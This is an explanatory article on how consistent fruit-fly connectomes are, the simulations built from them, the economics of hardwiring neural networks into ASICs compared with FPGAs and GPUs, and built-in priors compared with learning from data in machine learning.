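A circuit counts as hardwired only if it recurs from one animal to the next. To check this, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared three fly half-brains in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*. Two were the left and right sides of one female's brain, mapped in 2024, and the third came from an earlier map of about half of another female's brain.

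The two sides of the 2024 brain differ by only 27 neurons, out of roughly 32,000 that lie wholly within its central part. One in six cell types has a different number of neurons on the two sides, and one in three has a different number in the two flies, but the average difference is less than one neuron.

Connections are less consistent, especially weak ones. Schlegel and colleagues counted the synapses that connect one cell type to another. A connection with a single synapse in the earlier map had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of the other brain, and a 16% chance of appearing on both. Connections with more than ten synapses appeared in the other half-brains more than 90% of the time. These strong connections are 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses.

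The strength of a link also varies. A link with 30 synapses in the earlier map has 29 on average in the other brain, but a quarter of such links have fewer than 13. Some of this variation comes from errors in the maps, which Schlegel and colleagues estimate could alone explain about 65% of the variation between the two sides of one brain. They advise against interpreting differences of 30% or less. Some differences are probably real. One neuron that carries signals down to the nerve cord receives 34 synapses from a particular partner on the right side of the 2024 brain, but none on the left or in the other fly.

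On the left side of the 2024 brain, a large bundle of visual nerve fibres loops the wrong way around part of the mushroom body, yet the fibres still connect to their usual targets. This fits the idea that growing fibres recognise their partners rather than follow a fixed route.

The mushroom body is the main exception to this regularity. The 2024 brain had about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side, and the other female had 1,917. Because the cells' odour inputs are also largely random, the same fruit activates different sets of Kenyon cells in different flies, and each fly has to learn what its own pattern means.

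All three half-brains came from laboratory flies, and two came from the same fly. Flies raised in similar conditions could also have similar wiring partly because they had similar experiences. The strong connections are regular enough that development very likely sets most of them, but maps of flies raised in very different conditions would test this better.

### Feeding and grooming from synapse counts

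In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published the simplest simulation of a whole fly brain. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, explains how it works in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rises or falls as signals arrive and otherwise drifts back to its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and sends a signal to all its partners. The model needs a strength for every connection, and gets it from the formula

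strength = *w* × *s* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses in the connection, *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and *w* is a constant that is the same for every connection in the brain. The value of *n* comes from the map, and software predicts *s* from the appearance of the synapses. The researchers found *w* by trial and error. They also gave every neuron the same resting voltage, threshold, response time and signal delay, although real neurons differ in all of these.

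Suppose that a neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above the resting level, and that each excitatory synapse adds a quarter of a millivolt. The neuron then fires if 28 excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time. A connection of 40 synapses can trigger it alone, but a connection of five can do so only if other connections are active too.

When Shiu and colleagues switched on the neurons that taste sugar in a simulated fly brain, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Switching on the simulated touch neurons from the antennae activated the circuit for cleaning the antennae. The researchers then tested some of the feeding predictions in living flies, using light to activate particular neurons, and the results largely matched.

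This is good evidence that wiring alone can account for some simple behaviours, because the researchers adjusted only one number, which applied to the whole brain. However, feeding and grooming responses are short chains from a sense organ to a muscle, and the model only had to predict which neurons would become active. It had no body, and the same method may not work for behaviour that depends on precise timing. The formula is also least reliable where animals learn, because learning can weaken a connection without changing its number of synapses.

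### Vision needs a little training

A second 2024 model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Jakob Macke, one of its makers, is quoted by Michigan Public (2024) as saying that the map shows how information could flow from A to B but not which route the system actually uses. The researchers therefore had to find the neurons' missing properties another way.

The researchers took the connections among 64 types of visual cell from the map. According to Eon Systems, a company that uses the model, these amounted to tens of thousands of neurons across the field of view. The researchers then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, which set how quickly each cell type responds, its resting level, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. Cells of the same type shared these values, so training had to set only about 700 numbers.

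The model was never trained to match recordings from real neurons, but its activity agreed well with the results of 26 earlier studies of the fly's visual system. So knowing the wiring and the circuit's task was enough to predict what individual cell types do.

The wiring was not enough by itself, though. The researchers had to assume that the circuit's job is to detect motion, which they knew from decades of experiments. For most of the brain, nobody knows what the circuits do in enough detail to write down a training goal. The approach also depends on the connections being sparse. If every cell type connected to every other, training could lead to far more solutions, and many would look nothing like the fly's.

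### A walking controller with a fly's wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, went further and used the whole 2024 map to control a simulated body. Their system is called FlyGM. To take a step, it does the following:

1. A small trained network compresses 1,253 sensor readings, including joint angles, touch and low-resolution vision, into 32 numbers and passes them to the map's sensory neurons.
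2. Each neuron adds up the states of its input partners, weighted by the number of synapses and by whether the partner excites or inhibits.
3. A trained rule, the same for every neuron, combines this sum with a trained description of the particular neuron to give its new state.
4. A trained decoder reads the output neurons and sets 59 controls, mostly for the joints.

Training can change everything in these steps except the connections. Each model neuron's state is also a set of 32 numbers, so it can carry far more information than a real neuron's firing rate.

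Jin and colleagues trained FlyGM first to copy an existing controller that could already walk like a real fly, and then by trial and error with rewards. They did the same with three other networks. One had the fly's neurons but shuffled connections, with each neuron keeping its number of inputs and outputs. Another had the same number of neurons and connections, joined at random. The third was an ordinary layered network with more adjustable numbers than FlyGM. They measured how far, in degrees, the simulated fly's direction strayed from its target:

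| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM with all connections equally strong | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled connections | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |

FlyGM had the smallest error of the four networks in every condition and learned to copy the existing controller fastest. But the shuffled and random networks had connections of equal strength, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where the fly's real wiring still reduced the error by 19 to 37%.

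This shows that the pattern of connections helps, but not which feature of it helps. Shuffling also destroys the brain's left-right symmetry, its division into cell types and its preference for short connections. A body with matching left and right legs might be easier to control with any symmetrical network, whether or not it came from a fly.

The comparison is also better evidence of how easily a network learns to walk than of whether it can. The shuffled and layered networks both learned to walk, though less accurately. The controller that FlyGM learned to copy was a layered network with four layers of 512 units, the same shape as the one that did worse in the table. So a layered network can evidently control walking well when researchers train it differently.

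Two details suggest that FlyGM doesn't work the way a fly does. First, Jin and colleagues treated the signalling chemical glutamate as excitatory, but it is usually inhibitory in the fly's brain, and Berg and colleagues describe one glutamate-releasing neuron as inhibitory. Many of the model's connections therefore probably have the wrong sign. Second, the 2024 map lacks the nerve cord, so the trained decoder has to replace all the circuits that move a real fly's legs. The decoder reads 32 numbers from each of roughly 1,500 output neurons, which gives it a lot of information to learn from.

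Jin and colleagues also found that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity in FlyGM but not in the network with random connections. They take this as a sign that wiring produces specialisation. The evidence would be stronger if the patterns matched recordings of individual neurons in walking flies, as the visual model's activity matched recordings of individual cell types.

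A more modest approach takes very little from the map. Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026), in *FlyCNS*, measured how varied the connections running up and down between a fly's nerve cord and brain are. They then encouraged a simulated four-legged robot to divide its internal messages in the same proportion, about 55% up and 45% down, and let training settle everything else. With messages cut to about a fifth of the full amount, the robot scored 0.88 for following commands, compared with 0.93 with all messages. A similar network without the fly's proportion scored 0.44 for the same commands. However, the proportion is so close to an even split that a designer could have guessed it without data from a fly.

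### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington tested how much a trained system depends on having the right brain by connecting a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans to a simulated fly's body. They called the result a digital sphinx. The fly's senses fed into the worm's network, whose connections and response properties stayed fixed. A second network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles, and reinforcement learning trained this second network until the body walked like a real fly.

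The worm's network and a trained decoder together produced walking, although a worm has no legs. The group's explanation is that the walking pattern comes from the decoder's training, which can succeed with almost any network that turns its inputs into many different signals. Suppose 100 motor neurons produce 100 independent signals. A weighted sum of them has 100 adjustable weights, so it can exactly match any 100 chosen values of one muscle's activity. At 50 commands a second, that covers two seconds, long enough for many steps.

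The group began the project in December 2025, before the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The group posted its results in 2026, two weeks after the announcement and in response to it. Eon had joined a simulation of the fly's brain to the 2024 visual model and to a detailed body model with 87 joints. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect the parts. Srinivas Turaga, who helped make the visual model, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might walk. Philip Shiu, whose feeding model started this line of work and who now leads engineering at Eon, agreed that the system was not a full copy of a fly.

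Reviewers pointed out that Brunton's group had not tested its explanation by replacing the worm's network with a random one or shuffling its connections. One reviewer noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Another doubted that the worm's network would do as well at tasks that aren't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

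The sphinx and FlyGM are compatible. FlyGM's comparisons show that the fly's wiring makes it easier to train a good walker, and the sphinx shows that a system can learn to walk without that wiring. What the sphinx rules out is the inference from lifelike movement to a lifelike brain. The four models differ mainly in how much they leave to training:

| Model | Taken from the map | Assumed or trained |
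| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeding and grooming | Synapse counts and predicted signs | Identical neurons; one number set by trial and error |
| Motion vision | Connections among 64 cell types | About 700 numbers, trained to detect motion |
| FlyGM | Synapse counts and predicted signs | Input, output, response rule and a description of each neuron, trained to walk |
| Digital sphinx | A worm's connections | Neurons' responses assumed; output to the legs trained |

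### Flies playing video games

After the male map came out in September 2026, hobbyists released many videos in which a simulated fly brain seemed to play games. Gizmodo (2026) describes two of them. In Alex Wormuth's project, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulated the simulated fly's sensory neurons, its neural activity controlled the game, and damage to the player activated two dopamine neurons as a punishment. In Jessica Paquette's project, a simulated fly brain played Super Mario 64, and in the video Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

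Mineault looked for the programs behind these demonstrations and concluded that most don't show a full loop, in which the simulated brain senses the game, acts and then senses the result. The maker of one popular example, in which a fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted training it so heavily on one piece of music that it couldn't play others. The simulated fly also made little use of what it saw. Other projects placed a flexible trained network on top of the map or let training change the connections themselves, and in Mineault's view the fly's wiring hardly mattered in those cases. Such a system could probably play as well if the fly's connections were shuffled.

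One hobbyist did connect the whole circuit, from senses to movement and back. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that uses the feeding model's settings and receives images from a webcam. The activity of its leg motor neurons sets the speed of the motors on a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the simulated fly's senses of balance and leg position. The machine's own mechanism does the stepping, so the simulated brain controls only how fast each side moves.

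Downes (2026), in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, discusses a developer's attempt to get the male map to play the table-tennis game Pong. The simulation didn't improve with practice, and Downes suggests that fly brains may be unable to learn the game. But we can infer little about real flies from this result. A simulation like the feeding model can't learn, because its connections never change. If a programmer adds a rule for changing them, the outcome depends on that rule, which isn't part of the map.

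Mineault lists other things a map of connections leaves out, including how much current each synapse passes, how long signals take to arrive and the electrical properties of individual neurons. He still thinks wiring explains more of a fly's behaviour than of a mammal's. His example is the fly's internal compass, a physical ring of neurons whose connections make a patch of activity travel around the ring as the fly turns.

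### What would a sound test look like?

A good test should compare the real wiring with several altered versions. One could keep the number of connections between each pair of cell types but shuffle which members connect. Another could keep the distances between connected neurons, and a third the left-right symmetry. If a network that kept only the symmetry walked as well as the real one, the rest of the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing to that task. All the networks should get the same training, and the altered ones should not have weaker connections or less computing power. In another comparison by Jin and colleagues, FlyGM earned more than twice the reward of five standard network designs, but the comparison was uneven because limited memory restricted those designs to 4 to 16 numbers for each neuron's state, while FlyGM had 32.

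The test should also leave as little as possible to training. The male map makes this easier because it includes the nerve cord, and Berg and colleagues have identified which muscles the motor neurons control. A modeller could connect those neurons directly to the matching muscles of a simulated body, without a trained decoder. One reviewer of the sphinx noted that researchers defend training as a stand-in for the way development tunes a real nervous system. This defence is fair if cells of the same type share their trained values, as in the visual model, because so few values can do little to make up for wrong wiring. To check whether training has made up for wrong wiring, a modeller can also train a system on one behaviour and test it on another, for example by training it to walk and then seeing whether a touch on the antenna makes it groom.

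The most demanding test of a model is to predict what happens when particular neurons stop working. A model with the right mechanism should predict which types of neuron disrupt walking when silenced, and experimenters can check this in living flies. The feeding model has already passed a test of this kind. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, made a similar test possible for walking by using simulations of the fly's wiring to identify a circuit that could generate the walking rhythm without a rhythmic input. Brunton also helped to lead that study.

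This test can be run on FlyGM but not on the sphinx, because a worm's neurons have no counterparts in the fly to silence. Suppose 5% of the fly's cell types are essential for walking, meaning that silencing any one of them disrupts it. If FlyGM predicted that ten types were essential and seven of them were, random guessing would do as well less than once in ten million attempts. The network with shuffled connections, trained in the same way, should do no better than chance.

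## Is a small brain like a chip built for one task?

Systems such as FlyGM copy a fly's wiring into software that runs on ordinary computer hardware. Engineers can also build a circuit directly into a chip, which makes it faster and more efficient but impossible to change afterwards. People who compare a small brain to an ASIC, a chip built for one task, have this trade-off in mind.

### From general-purpose processor to ASIC

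A general-purpose processor, like the one in a laptop, works through a list of instructions stored in memory. It fetches each instruction, decodes it, fetches the numbers it needs, does the arithmetic and stores the result. The same chip can do a different job if it is given a different list. A graphics processor (GPU) also runs programs, but it applies each instruction to many numbers at once, which suits images and neural networks.

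An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a grid of small logic blocks joined by wires. Engineers choose how the blocks connect after the chip leaves the factory and can change the connections later. In an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), the factory fixes the connections permanently.

Flexible chips use a lot of energy. Encoding high-definition video, for example, mostly involves simple sums on small numbers. On a general-purpose processor, each instruction takes about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), although the sum itself needs less than one. A single frame takes about 8.6 billion instructions, or 1.2 joules. An ASIC, a chip built for one task, can encode the frame with about a 500th of that energy.

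*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) is the standard source of measurements for FPGAs. Kuon and Rose built a set of test circuits both as FPGAs and as ASICs, which are chips designed for one task, using the same generation of manufacturing technology. The FPGA versions were three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power for switching. They also took up about 35 times as much chip area, or 18 times if the circuits could use the multipliers and memory blocks that manufacturers build into FPGAs. The gap varied a lot from circuit to circuit, and newer chips may differ.

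| Hardware | Chip area compared with an ASIC | Energy or power compared with an ASIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose processors, encoding video | about 500 times | about 500 times |
| The same processors with units that do many sums per instruction | about 36 times | about 50 times |
| The same processors with units designed for each step of the encoding | about the same | about 3 times |
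| FPGA, various circuits | 18 to 35 times | about 14 times |

Engineers still use FPGAs because an ASIC takes longer to bring to market and its design costs far more.

### A language model fixed in silicon

A start-up called Taalas has done this with a whole neural network. Its HC1 chip contains the weights, or connection strengths, of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic, a co-founder of the company, reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for one user. According to Bajic, this is nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, and the chip uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

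Most of the HC1's speed comes from not having to move the weights. A GPU keeps them in separate memory and fetches all of them for each new token. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights, which take up about eight gigabytes at one byte each. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a top GPU's memory speed as eight terabytes a second, which would limit it to about 1,000 tokens a second for one user. The GPU would have to move 136 terabytes a second to match the HC1. Fixed weights also need less space, because a rewritable memory cell may be more than ten times as large as a read-only one.

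Bajic's comparison favours the HC1, because a GPU can raise its total output by using each weight it fetches for many users at once. The HC1 also stores its weights roughly, with only three or six bits each, and Bajic concedes that this lowers the quality of the answers. Wright and colleagues add that fixing the weights doesn't remove all the memory traffic, because the chip still has to store and reread a growing record of the conversation.

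The chip can't run any other model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024, which is old for the field.

### How many chips pay for the design?

A company should design a special chip only if it will use enough of them. Let *F* be the cost of the design, which the company pays once. Let *g* be what each general-purpose chip costs over its lifetime, including electricity, and *s* the same for each special chip. For *N* chips, the totals are:

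- general-purpose chips: *gN*
- special chips: *F* + *sN*

They are equal when

*N* = *F* / (*g* − *s*)

Suppose designing the special chip costs $30 million, roughly what Bajic says Taalas spent on its first product. If a general-purpose chip costs $2,000 and a special one $500, the two options both cost $40 million at 30,000,000 / 1,500 = 20,000 chips. A company that needs only 5,000 chips would pay $10 million for general-purpose ones and $32.5 million for special ones.

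Making the special chip cheaper reduces the number the company needs to recover the design cost, but it would still need 15,000 even if each chip cost nothing to make and run.

An FPGA can be the best choice in between. Suppose that an FPGA design costs $3 million and each chip costs $1,200 over its lifetime:

| Chips needed | General-purpose | FPGA | ASIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $4 million | $5.4 million | $31 million |
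| 20,000 | $40 million | $27 million | $40 million |
| 50,000 | $100 million | $63 million | $55 million |

With these prices, the FPGA is cheapest from 3,750 chips to about 38,600.

The calculation assumes that the task stays the same. A company that needs 8,000 chips a year takes two and a half years to reach 20,000. If the task changes after two years, it has spent $38 million on 16,000 special chips when general-purpose ones would have cost $32 million. It could have reprogrammed general-purpose chips, but it has to scrap the special ones and pay for another design.

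Language models change often. Wright and colleagues think fixed chips make sense now because one model can do many jobs, and they expect companies to replace the chips about once a year. In the example above, a company would have to use 20,000 chips every year or find a cheaper way to redesign them.

In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed and simulated, but didn't build, a set of 16 chips for a model with about 120 billion weights. Printing the weights directly into the silicon would need more than $6 billion of photomasks, the stencils that manufacturers use to print circuits. Liu and colleagues instead encode the weights in the wiring of a few upper layers, so that all the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. They estimate that the first version would cost $184 million and each later version with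 new weights $44.3 million. If a redesign in the earlier example were cheaper in the same proportion, the break-even volume would fall from 20,000 chips to about 4,800.

They also estimate that their chips would produce about 12.7 times as much text per dollar as GPUs over three years if the model never changed, and 8.6 times as much if it changed every year. But they assume that each GPU produces only 45 tokens a second, which is very low for a chip that can serve many users at once. If each GPU produced nine times as many, the advantage with yearly changes would disappear.

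### Translating the terms into biology

The comparison with animals treats an inherited circuit as the special chip and a brain that learns as the general-purpose one:

| Chips | Animals |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of the design | Generations of selection that shape the circuit |
| Number of chips | Population size |
| Lifetime cost of each chip | What each animal spends on growing and running its brain |
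| A changed task | A changed environment |
| Power | Metabolic energy |

This fits the usual claim well. Larger populations and more stable environments should favor inherited circuits over learning.

But the formula has no term for lifespan, and a short life is half of the argument for inherited behaviour. The break-even lifespan depends on how much an animal loses while it is learning. Computers hardly face this problem, because a programmer can write a program once and copy it to a million machines in seconds. An animal's learned skills are mostly lost when it dies, and its offspring have to learn them again. A comparison of learned and inherited behaviour should therefore count what each animal loses while learning, which the chip comparison leaves out. So the chip comparison supports the argument from large numbers but has little bearing on the argument from short lives.

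### Who pays for the design?

A chip company can spend $30 million before it sells anything because it expects to recover the money later. Evolution can't do this, because each version of a circuit has to compete with the existing one in its own generation. A circuit that would be excellent only after a thousand generations of poor versions is therefore unlikely to evolve, however large the population. Learning can sometimes help such a circuit evolve, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

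On the other hand, many inherited circuits can evolve in small steps that each help a little. These circuits have no equivalent of a chip's break-even volume, because each step was already worthwhile.

A larger population also finds useful mutations sooner, whereas selling more chips spreads the cost of the design without changing the total. In the earlier example of a mutation that arises once in 100 million copies of a gene, the mutation appears about once in every 50 million animals, whatever the population size. That number of animals is fixed, like the cost of designing a chip, but a large population reaches it in fewer generations.

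Large numbers also help evolution improve learning. In the chip formula, by contrast, a larger volume always favours the special chip, because the company buys its general-purpose chips ready-made, and their designers have already spread the design cost over millions of customers. The nearest biological equivalent to buying a ready-made chip is common descent, in which a new species inherits a learning mechanism that its ancestors evolved and selection only has to adjust it. Lotem and Halpern similarly argue that one learning process, differently tuned, could account for very different minds.

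### A fixed circuit can still learn

Insects learn too much to be compared to a chip that never changes. But few chips built for one task are completely fixed. The HC1, for example, can adjust the effect of its permanent weights with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small sets of extra numbers. A typical adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the grid's nearly 17 million weights.

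The mushroom body is similar in that a fly keeps the same wiring into its Kenyon cells and adjusts the connections out of them. But engineers normally train an adapter on other machines before loading it, whereas the fly adjusts its connections as it feeds.

A more serious problem is that a general-purpose processor is also fixed hardware. Every copy has the same wiring, which never changes, and the processor is flexible because people can give it different programs. Nobody loads programs into a human brain, and when a person learns, the brain's connections change. A fly's connections can change too, so in this respect its brain is less rigidly wired than a laptop's processor.

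A hardwired chip can still do many tasks. The HC1's weights are fixed, but it can answer questions on almost any subject because the text a user types in acts partly as a program. Liu and colleagues use this to argue that a chip with one general model wired into it is still a general-purpose device. Similarly, Lange and Sprekeler's networks learned to explore during their simulated lives without any change in their connection strengths.

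An engineer could also build an ASIC whose only task is to learn which smells predict food, with the same design in every copy. The mushroom body is quite close to this, since its main job is narrow but what it stores depends on each fly's experience.

### A general core with special circuits around it

A large brain isn't much like a general-purpose chip either, because it contains many specialised circuits, such as the grid cells that rat pups have before they can walk properly.

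The chip in a mobile phone may be a better model for both kinds of brain. It has a general-purpose core alongside several accelerators, which are circuits for jobs such as handling video, pictures or radio signals. In the video-encoding example, the processors with special units for each step used only about three times as much energy as an ASIC and were still programmable. Wright and colleagues expect that even a chip with a fixed model will need programmable hardware beside it. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

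On this view, small and large brains both have accelerators and a more flexible core, but in different amounts. If Kenyon cells are a fair measure of the core, it makes up a far larger share of a honeybee's brain than of a fruit fly's.

The phone comparison also has a weakness, because the parts of a brain are less separate than those of a phone. Experience can change a brain's specialized circuits, whereas a phone's video circuit stays the same however many films its owner watches. In rats raised inside spheres, for example, place cells carried less information about position than in other rats.

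A processor or GPU uses much of its energy moving instructions and data between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. The HC1 saves energy by keeping its weights where it uses them, and brains of all sizes also store connection strengths where they use them, in the synapses. A human brain therefore has one of an ASIC's main advantages but can still learn. Animals may face a much weaker trade-off between flexibility and efficiency than chip designers do, and the 500-fold energy gap in video encoding is poor evidence about the gap between instinct and learning.

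### A honeybee's motion detector in hardware

Engineers have tested the comparison more directly by copying an insect circuit into a chip. Flying bees judge how fast their surroundings move past them, and use this to stay in the middle of a corridor and estimate how far they have travelled.

The classic model of insect motion vision is the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, which works as follows:

1. It receives signals from two neighbouring points in the eye.
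2. It delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from the other.
3. It does the same in the opposite direction and subtracts the second result from the first.

If the points are 2 degrees apart and the delay is 20 milliseconds, an edge moving at 100 degrees a second reaches the second point just as the delayed signal from the first arrives, and the response is strong.

A detector like this can't measure speed reliably when the bee flies past a pattern. At 100 degrees a second, a striped wall that repeats every 20 degrees produces 5 cycles a second, and one that repeats every 10 degrees produces 10. The detector responds to the number of cycles per second, so the two walls would seem to move at different speeds, but real bees are hardly affected by the width of the stripes.

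In *A Model for an Angular Velocity-Tuned Motion Detector*, Cope, Sabo and colleagues (2016) suggested a solution that uses two sets of detectors, one with a shorter delay than the other. The model adds up each set's responses across the field of view and divides one total by the other. Higher contrast raises both totals, so its effect largely cancels out, as does much of the effect of stripe width. The researchers fitted the model to recordings from bee neurons, then tested it on flight behaviour they had not used for fitting. Simulated bees flew down corridors much as real ones do, and strayed from the middle in similar small ways.

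Cope and colleagues also argued that this design would save a bee a lot of energy. A separate circuit for measuring speed would need its own neurons for every point in the field of view, while an extension of the existing detectors would need only a few neurons after their signals had been added up. If the extra circuit had five neurons and the bee saw 5,000 points, the separate design would need 25,000 neurons and the extension only five. The comparison between a chip's power use and an animal's metabolic energy works best here, because a chip designer would also avoid copying a circuit 5,000 times if one copy could do the job. But evolution also has another reason to build on old circuits, because it can't start from scratch.

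One of the researchers, James Marshall, later co-founded the company Opteran. Opteran's *Robots with Insect Brains* says the company chose the honeybee because it can navigate up to 10 kilometres despite its small brain. According to Opteran's *Fewer Than 10,000 Pixels is Enough for Autonomy* (2021), the company's first product, Flow, was a motion-sensing method based on the bee's visual system. It could run on an FPGA or a custom chip at up to 10,000 frames a second, using less than half a watt. With Flow, a drone weighing under 250 grams could fly itself using a single camera of fewer than 10,000 pixels.

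Before Opteran, Köhler, Röchter and colleagues had fitted more than 10,000 insect motion detectors into an FPGA attached to a camera (*Bio-inspired motion detection in an FPGA-based smart camera module*). Opteran arranged the detectors in a new way. Marshall (2022), in *Natural Intelligence Outperforms Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy and Vision*, says that this arrangement reproduced the bees' behaviour and was twice as accurate as FlowNet2s, a neural network trained to measure motion. The comparison is weak evidence against learned methods in general, because it used three test patterns and a small network that was already several years old.

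Flow resembles an ASIC in that it does one job, needs no training, and has the same rules in every copy. But it ran on an FPGA, which is reprogrammable, and Opteran later stopped relying on special hardware. Tech.eu's *The third wave of AI is here* (2024) quotes the company as saying that it puts its algorithms "on any machine", including robot dogs and drones, and reports that SAFELOG, a German maker of warehouse robots, would use them. Opteran now describes its product as "general purpose neuromorphic software" that runs on cheap, low-end chips.

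Software was enough, probably because a special chip would have brought little benefit. Flow could handle 10,000 frames a second, but the cameras on the development kit that Marshall described ran at 150, or 1.5% of that. By Kuon and Rose's average, an ASIC might cut the power from half a watt to about 0.04 watts, but that would make little difference to a drone whose motors use far more. Warehouse robots also sell in much smaller numbers than phones, so a special chip would probably not reach its break-even volume.

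A flying honeybee uses roughly a twentieth of a watt for its whole body, about a tenth of the upper limit for Flow alone. So even a well-designed copy of a small part of the bee's brain could use far more power than the whole bee does. Insect-sized machines may therefore need special hardware. An EU project called InsectNeuroNano has built a first laboratory prototype of a chip that mimics insect brain function, but one of its researchers told the European Commission that the technology would take around ten years to reach the real world.

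## Should artificial systems be given built-in priors or learn everything from data?

Opteran's engineers copied a honeybee's motion detector, so their product could measure motion without any training. Most AI developers now start instead with random connection strengths and train the network on as much data as they can get.

No system can learn from data alone, though. Suppose the first four numbers in a series are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula

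*y* = 2*x* + (4/3)(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *x*, and then 42. Both answers fit the data, and people choose 10 because they prefer simple rules. Zador uses this series to explain why flexible networks need so much data.

An inductive bias, or built-in prior, is whatever makes a learning system favour some solutions before it has seen any data. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data. So the disagreement is about how much bias to build in, and whether people or an automatic process should choose that bias.

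### Nine weights or 614,656

Each MNIST digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. Suppose a network's first layer turns it into another 28-by-28 grid, in which each unit responds to some feature, such as a vertical edge, at its own position.

In a fully connected layer, every output unit has a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer adds two restrictions. Each output unit connects only to the 3-by-3 patch of pixels around its own position, and all the output units use the same nine weights. Ignoring the incomplete patches at the border, the counts are:

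| Layer | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| Every output unit connects to every pixel | 784 × 784 = 614,656 |
| Each output unit connects to its own 3-by-3 patch | 784 × 9 = 7,056 |
| All the patches use the same weights | 9 |

A layer typically detects many features at once. To detect 32 features, a convolutional layer needs 288 weights, while a fully connected layer needs 19.7 million. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the fully connected layer needs about 280 million times as many weights as the convolutional one.

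Connecting each unit to a small patch assumes that the pixels that matter for a feature lie close together. Reusing the weights assumes that a feature looks the same wherever it appears, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. Neither assumption describes an edge or a digit, so the network still has to learn its nine numbers from data.

A convolutional network's advantage depends heavily on its built-in assumptions about images. If the pixels of every digit image were scrambled in the same way, a fully connected network would learn the digits as well as before, because it never used the fact that some pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would lose most of its advantage. Reusing weights can also be a mistake in a spectrogram, a picture of sound with pitch on the vertical axis, because the same shape higher up is a different note.

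### When data overtake a prior

In simple statistical problems, such as fitting a linear formula to noisy measurements, the error that remains after training is roughly

error ≈ *σ*²*p*/*n* + *b*²

Here *p* is the number of weights, *n* is the number of examples and *σ*² measures the noise. The last term, *b*², is the error caused by a wrong assumption, which no amount of data removes. Suppose that *σ*² = 1, and compare a restricted model with 100 weights and a slightly wrong assumption (*b*² = 0.05) with a flexible one that has 10,000 weights and makes no wrong assumption:

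| Examples | Error of the restricted model | Error of the flexible model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 0.055 | 0.5 |
| 198,000 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A built-in prior can help a great deal when examples are few, but it does harm when they are many unless its assumption is exactly right. The number of examples a flexible model needs to overtake the restricted one depends on how wrong the assumption is. Large neural networks don't follow this pattern closely, because they often work well with more weights than examples, but image recognition has gone through a similar change.

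Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. In 2020, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, introduced the vision transformer, which applies the type of network behind large language models to images. A transformer's main operation, attention, can combine any part of the input with any other, and training determines which parts it combines. The researchers cut each photograph into 196 patches and fed them to the transformer much like the words of a sentence. Before training, the network had no information about which patches were neighbours.

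The transformers trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million photographs, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training first on about 300 million photographs, the best transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 87.54% for a very large convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much computing to train. Its position codes for neighbouring patches had become similar, so it had learned much of what convolution builds in.

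This result needs two qualifications. The vision transformer still has priors, since it cuts the image into square patches and applies the same weights to each. And the convolutional networks of 2020 could have used more data and computing. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and reported in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that they did about as well as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. In the formula, *b*² for convolution seems to be small, so the prior did little harm even when there was enough data that it no longer helped.

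### Where built-in structure still pays

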